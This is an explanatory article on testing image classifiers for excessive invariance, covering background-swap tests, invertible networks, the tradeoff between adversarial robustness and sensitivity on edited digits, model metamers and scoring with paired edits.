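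A classifier that relies on the lawn behind a dog will still pass a test that moves the dog around that lawn, so the tester has to replace the lawn first. The tester puts the dog in a kitchen, keeps only the pictures that the classifier still labels "dog", and then moves the dog around the kitchen. If the label stays the same, that stability must come mostly from the dog, since a kitchen is little evidence of one. The share of pictures that lose the "dog" label when the background changes is just as informative. If 5% lose it, the lawn mattered little, but if 60% do, most of the stability in the original shift test may have come from the lawn. Several new backgrounds are better than one, because a kitchen could itself lead the classifier to predict something else, such as "oven".

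The same approach works for colour or texture. Suppose a classifier has a flip rate of 4% under rotation. The tester converts the pictures to grey, keeps those that still get the right label, and rotates them again. A flip rate of 5% would mean that colour contributed little to the invariance, while 25% would suggest that it contributed a lot. Grey pictures may be unfamiliar to the classifier, though, which can raise the flip rate by itself. To allow for this, the tester can repeat the procedure with a change that seems irrelevant to the class but lowers accuracy by about as much, such as mild blur. If the flip rate for blurred pictures is only 6%, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the 25%.

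## Testing changes that should alter the prediction

A classifier that has learned what a dog is still labels the image "dog" when the dog moves to a kitchen, but not when a wolf replaces the dog. The control with pairs from different classes is only a rough test of whether the label changes when it should, because a classifier can tell a dog from a lorry by colour or background. A harder test changes only the features that make the animal a dog.

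A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps the same prediction when a change to the input changes the true class. A constant classifier is the extreme case, but accurate classifiers can have the same fault.

### Same logits, different object

An ImageNet classifier turns about 150,000 brightness values into 1,000 logits, so many different pictures must share the same logits. That is harmless if they all show the same kind of thing. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that lets researchers look directly at pictures with the same logits.

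Their network is invertible, which means that its output has as many numbers as the picture and determines the picture exactly. The classifier uses some of these numbers as logits and ignores the rest. The researchers made test pictures in three steps:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its unused numbers.
3. Put the two sets together and run the network backwards.

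The new picture has exactly the logits of A, and so the same class probabilities.

A two-pixel example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a picture with pixels a and b shows a left lamp if a is larger and a right lamp if b is larger. In the training pictures, left lamps also happen to be brighter overall, so the network predicts "left" when the sum a + b is above 4.5 and doesn't use the difference a − b. The left lamp (5, 1) has a sum of 6 and a difference of 4, and the right lamp (1, 2) has a sum of 3 and a difference of −1. Combining the first picture's sum with the second's difference gives (2.5, 3.5), which shows a right lamp, but the network still predicts "left".

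With ImageNet photographs, the new pictures looked like B, whichever picture supplied the logits. The network's error rate was 29.5%, about the same as the 28.7% of VGG19, a common network at the time, so the result does not come from an unusually poor classifier. The result also does not depend on invertibility. The researchers found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 when they adjusted the pixels of one picture until its logits nearly matched those of another.

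They demonstrated this with examples and did not measure how often people would name the object in B. The networks are also old. But the examples show that a classifier can get most photographs right while its logits leave out much of what people use to tell the classes apart.

### Why training leaves class information unused

Image classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class. Suppose the lamp network uses the sum to give the right class a probability of 0.999 on every training picture. Its loss is then about 0.001, so learning to compare the two pixels could lower it by no more than that.

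Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I. If y is the class, z_s the logits and z_n the unused numbers, the information that picture x carries about its class splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training raises the first term but does not reward the network for removing class information from z_n, even when the logits carry enough to classify the training pictures. In their network for handwritten digits, a second classifier that saw only z_n did better than the one that used the logits.

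They therefore proposed a different loss. The second classifier is trained to predict the class from the unused numbers, while the main network is trained to make it fail and still classify correctly. To test the new loss, they added a shortcut feature to the training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge identified the digit, and in the other, each digit had its own background texture. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

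| Network | Errors without the pixel | Errors with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three misclassified fewer than 1% of digits while the planted feature was in place. The new loss helped, but many errors remained. One reason may be that the loss trains the network to put all class information into the logits, including the planted feature, without specifying which information defines a digit.

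### When robustness requires a wrong answer

Adversarial training can also make a network excessively invariant. Engineers often use this method to protect networks against adversarial examples. For each training picture, they search for the most harmful change below a fixed size and train the network to keep the original label despite it. This assumes that no change below that size alters the true class.

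Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain what happens when the assumption is false. A one-dimensional example is enough to see the problem. Suppose the pictures are plain grey cards with brightness from 0 to 12, and a card is truly dark below 5 and light above it. The data contain only dark cards of brightness 3 and light cards of brightness 9. Three classifiers get all of them right:

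| Rule for "light" | Stable under changes up to 1? | Stable under changes up to 2.5? | Cards it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | yes | no | none |
| Above 6 | yes | yes | 5 to 6 |
| Above 5 or below 1.5 | yes | no | below 1.5 |

A change of 2.5 can move a dark card from 3 to 5.5, which makes it a light card. The correct classifier changes its prediction, and the robustness test counts this as an error. The classifier with its border at 6 passes because it still calls the new card dark. Its border lies halfway between the two kinds of card in the data, so training for maximum robustness leads to this rule.

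Testing with smaller changes doesn't solve the problem. Changes of up to 1 never alter the class of these cards, but they never reach the cards below 1.5, so the test misses the last classifier's faults. The changes would have to go up to 3 to reach the darkest cards, and changes above 2 can alter the class.

The conflict would disappear with a measure of distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because you could then label any picture by its nearest labelled example. Pixel distance isn't such a measure. The researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph that changed it by the same pixel distance. People can't see the noise, but a classifier that ignores every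 change of that size must also ignore the pineapple.

### Digits that people relabelled

To test this on real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues edited handwritten digits so that people would read them differently. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the closest picture of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like it. One version changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average when it succeeded. The others could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

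Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Edits succeeded for 55% of the digits with few changed pixels, 21% with the limit of 0.3 and 37% with the limit of 0.4. Edits made by hand with the limit of 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with people. The edited rows include only digits that people had relabelled, so agreement means giving the new label.

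| Digits | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained up to 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Pixels changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixels changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Three other robust models also did worse than the ordinary network on every kind of edit. The researchers did not use any of the classifiers to make the edits, so the edits were not tailored to the robust ones. The samples are small, though. If the 0.3 row is based on 21 digits, the ordinary network's 33% is seven digits, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 55%. The trend across networks that the researchers trained themselves is more convincing. Those networks agreed with people less when their adversarial training used larger changes.

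The problem occurred even in a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. A proof showed that, for at least 87% of test digits, the classifier would keep the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4. On all 100 digits that the program had edited within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier keeps the original label, which was no longer right for many of these digits.

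*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to get this kind of robustness. A classifier can first turn every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Most small changes in brightness then have no effect. But two pictures that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical, so no later layer can tell them apart.

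Such classifiers still do well on ordinary test digits because the collection contains few borderline cases. It also contains features that are too robust. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives changes of up to 0.4, although it doesn't make a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than the ordinary network's did. Training a classifier to ignore irrelevant changes can therefore make it more sensitive to relevant ones.

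Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are very large compared with the 8/255, or about 0.03, that researchers often use for colour photographs. Even within that smaller limit, an attack sometimes changes the true class of a picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small study that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would level off near 90%, because some attacks produce pictures that no longer fit their labels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives two examples within the 8/255 limit: after the attacks, most people saw a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Some changed predictions within that limit are therefore correct.

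### Model metamers

Researchers can also check a network's invariances without choosing an edit in advance. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made pictures that are metamers for a network and asked people what the pictures showed.

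They began with random noise and a natural photograph, and chose one stage of the network. If A is the list of the network's activations for the photograph at that stage and A′ the list for the noise, they adjusted the pixels of the noise, in 24,000 steps, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

An exact match in activations at one stage would guarantee the same prediction, but the match is never perfect. The researchers therefore kept a picture only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations were much closer to the photograph's than those of random pairs are to each other.

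They did this for 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as dogs, chairs and clocks. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. On natural photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version were right 89% of the time, and online participants did at least as well.

People could recognise metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. All ten ordinary ImageNet networks in the study showed this decline, including five that had also trained on larger datasets. Feather and colleagues then tried several changes:

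| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still near guessing at the last stages |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | No detectable improvement |
| Training with random noise | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better at late stages, but worse than for photographs |
| Less aliasing in the network | Much better at intermediate stages, little better at the last ones |
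| Smoother metamers | Better, but less so than with adversarial training |

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but in the digit experiment it made classifiers more excessively invariant. Both results can hold because the tests measure different things. The digit test checks the predicted class after an edit of limited size, while the metamer test matches all the activations at a stage, with no limit on how much the picture changes. A network may have features closer to people's and still place the border between two classes too far out. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so robustness itself doesn't seem to explain the gain.

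A metamer that looks like noise also differs from a 3 that has become a 5, because it has lost its class without gaining another. A classifier with no option for "none of these" still has to give it some label. Metamers are therefore weak evidence about errors on ordinary photographs. They are more relevant to the basis sense of having learned a class, because they show that a network can respond as it does to a dog when the image contains nothing a person would recognise as a dog.

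### More recent networks

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, extended the test to vision transformers and newer convolutional networks. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable. The researchers then made metamers for several networks at once, switching from one network to the next every few steps. This produced late-stage metamers that still showed the object when they used four convolutional networks, but it worked much less well with four transformers. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking pictures, but other networks often failed to recognise what the pictures showed.

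The recognition scores come from about 25 other networks, not from people. Feather and colleagues had found that the two correlate closely, so when people can't recognize one network's metamers, other networks usually can't either. This suggests that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network. An image that several different networks must all recognize is less likely to depend on them.

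Other searches start from a photograph and change it as much as possible while the prediction stays the same. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found continuous paths between photographs that look completely different to people, and a network's confidence in the original class hardly changed along these paths. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that pictures from a related search transfer to other networks much less well than ordinary adversarial examples, and that no controlled study has yet measured how people see such pictures. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the metamer method to networks that work on graphs instead of pictures.

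### Scoring pairs of edits

Making metamers requires access to the inside of the network. A tester who can see only the predicted classes can use pairs of edits instead. For each picture the classifier labels correctly, the tester makes one edit that keeps the class and one that changes it to another class on the classifier's list. The classifier passes if it keeps its label after the first edit and gives the correct new label after the second.

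The edit that keeps the class should change the pixels at least as much as the edit that changes the class. Otherwise, a classifier that changes its prediction after any large edit could pass both parts of the test. Such pairs are often easy to make. Shifting a 3 by two pixels changes more of the picture than closing its gaps to make an 8, and giving a dog a new background changes more than replacing its head with a wolf's. People should then label both edited pictures, as with any doubtful transformation, and the tester should drop pairs on which they disagree.

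The table shows invented results for three classifiers on 100 pairs each.

| | Right new label after the class changes | Wrong label after the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label after the class-keeping edit** | Insensitive 8, unstable 40, competent 86 | Insensitive 88, unstable 5, competent 9 |
| **Different label after the class-keeping edit** | Insensitive 1, unstable 50, competent 4 | Insensitive 3, unstable 5, competent 1 |

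The flip rate after class-keeping edits is 4% for the insensitive classifier and 5% for the competent one, so an ordinary invariance test would rank the insensitive one slightly higher. After class-changing edits, the unstable and competent classifiers both give the right new label 90% of the time. Only the share of passed pairs separates all three classifiers: 8% for the insensitive one, 40% for the unstable one and 86% for the competent one. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the competent classifier's share is about 78% to 91%.

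The two edits must start from the same picture. If a classifier passes 60% of the tests for each kind of edit, it could pass both tests on anywhere from 20% to 60% of pictures, and the exact share can't be calculated from the two averages.

Pairs in the bottom right cell can reveal a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the lawn behind the dog fails both parts, because its label changes with the background and not with the animal, while a classifier that is merely insensitive fails only one.

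The tester should also edit in both directions, from dog to wolf and from wolf to dog, because a fault may show up in only one. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) give an example with points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is almost always right on ordinary test points. Increasing the ignored coordinates moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. For a point on the outer sphere, moving some of its length into the ignored coordinates changes the prediction, although the point stays on its sphere. A tester who tried only class-changing edits of outer points would have missed the fault.

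### Whether people are the right standard

All these tests use people's labels to decide whether the class has changed. This works for edited digits. No writer's intention can settle what an edited digit is, so it is a 5 if readers agree that it is. For some other classes, people's labels can be wrong. Whether a tissue slide shows a tumour does not depend on what an untrained person sees in 0.3 seconds, so the label should come from an expert or, better, a further medical test.

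Classifiers may use real patterns that people can't see. Paired edits allow for this, because people decide only what the edited picture shows, and the classifier may use any feature to reach the same answer. The metamer test is more demanding, since it requires a network to share people's invariances. Passing it still proves little, because a system that merely copied its input would also pass, as Feather and colleagues point out.

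They also consider whether each person, like each network, has invariances that others don't share. If so, unrecognisable metamers might be normal for any system that recognises things. Nobody can test this with the same method, because it requires access to all the activations in a brain. Their main reply is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made metamers more recognisable, so peculiarities this large are avoidable. Other networks also failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that the problem is not just a peculiarity of human vision.

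Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, have begun to measure people's invariances more directly. They change a photograph step by step, briefly show the original and the changed version, and ask which one matches a third picture. The experiment adjusts the size of the change after each answer until it finds the point at which people begin to notice. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones, which the researchers interpret as a poorer match between people and the network at the early stages. The method still relies on a network to choose the directions of change, so it can't find human invariances in other directions. It also measures whether people notice a difference, but people can see that two dogs differ and still call both dogs.
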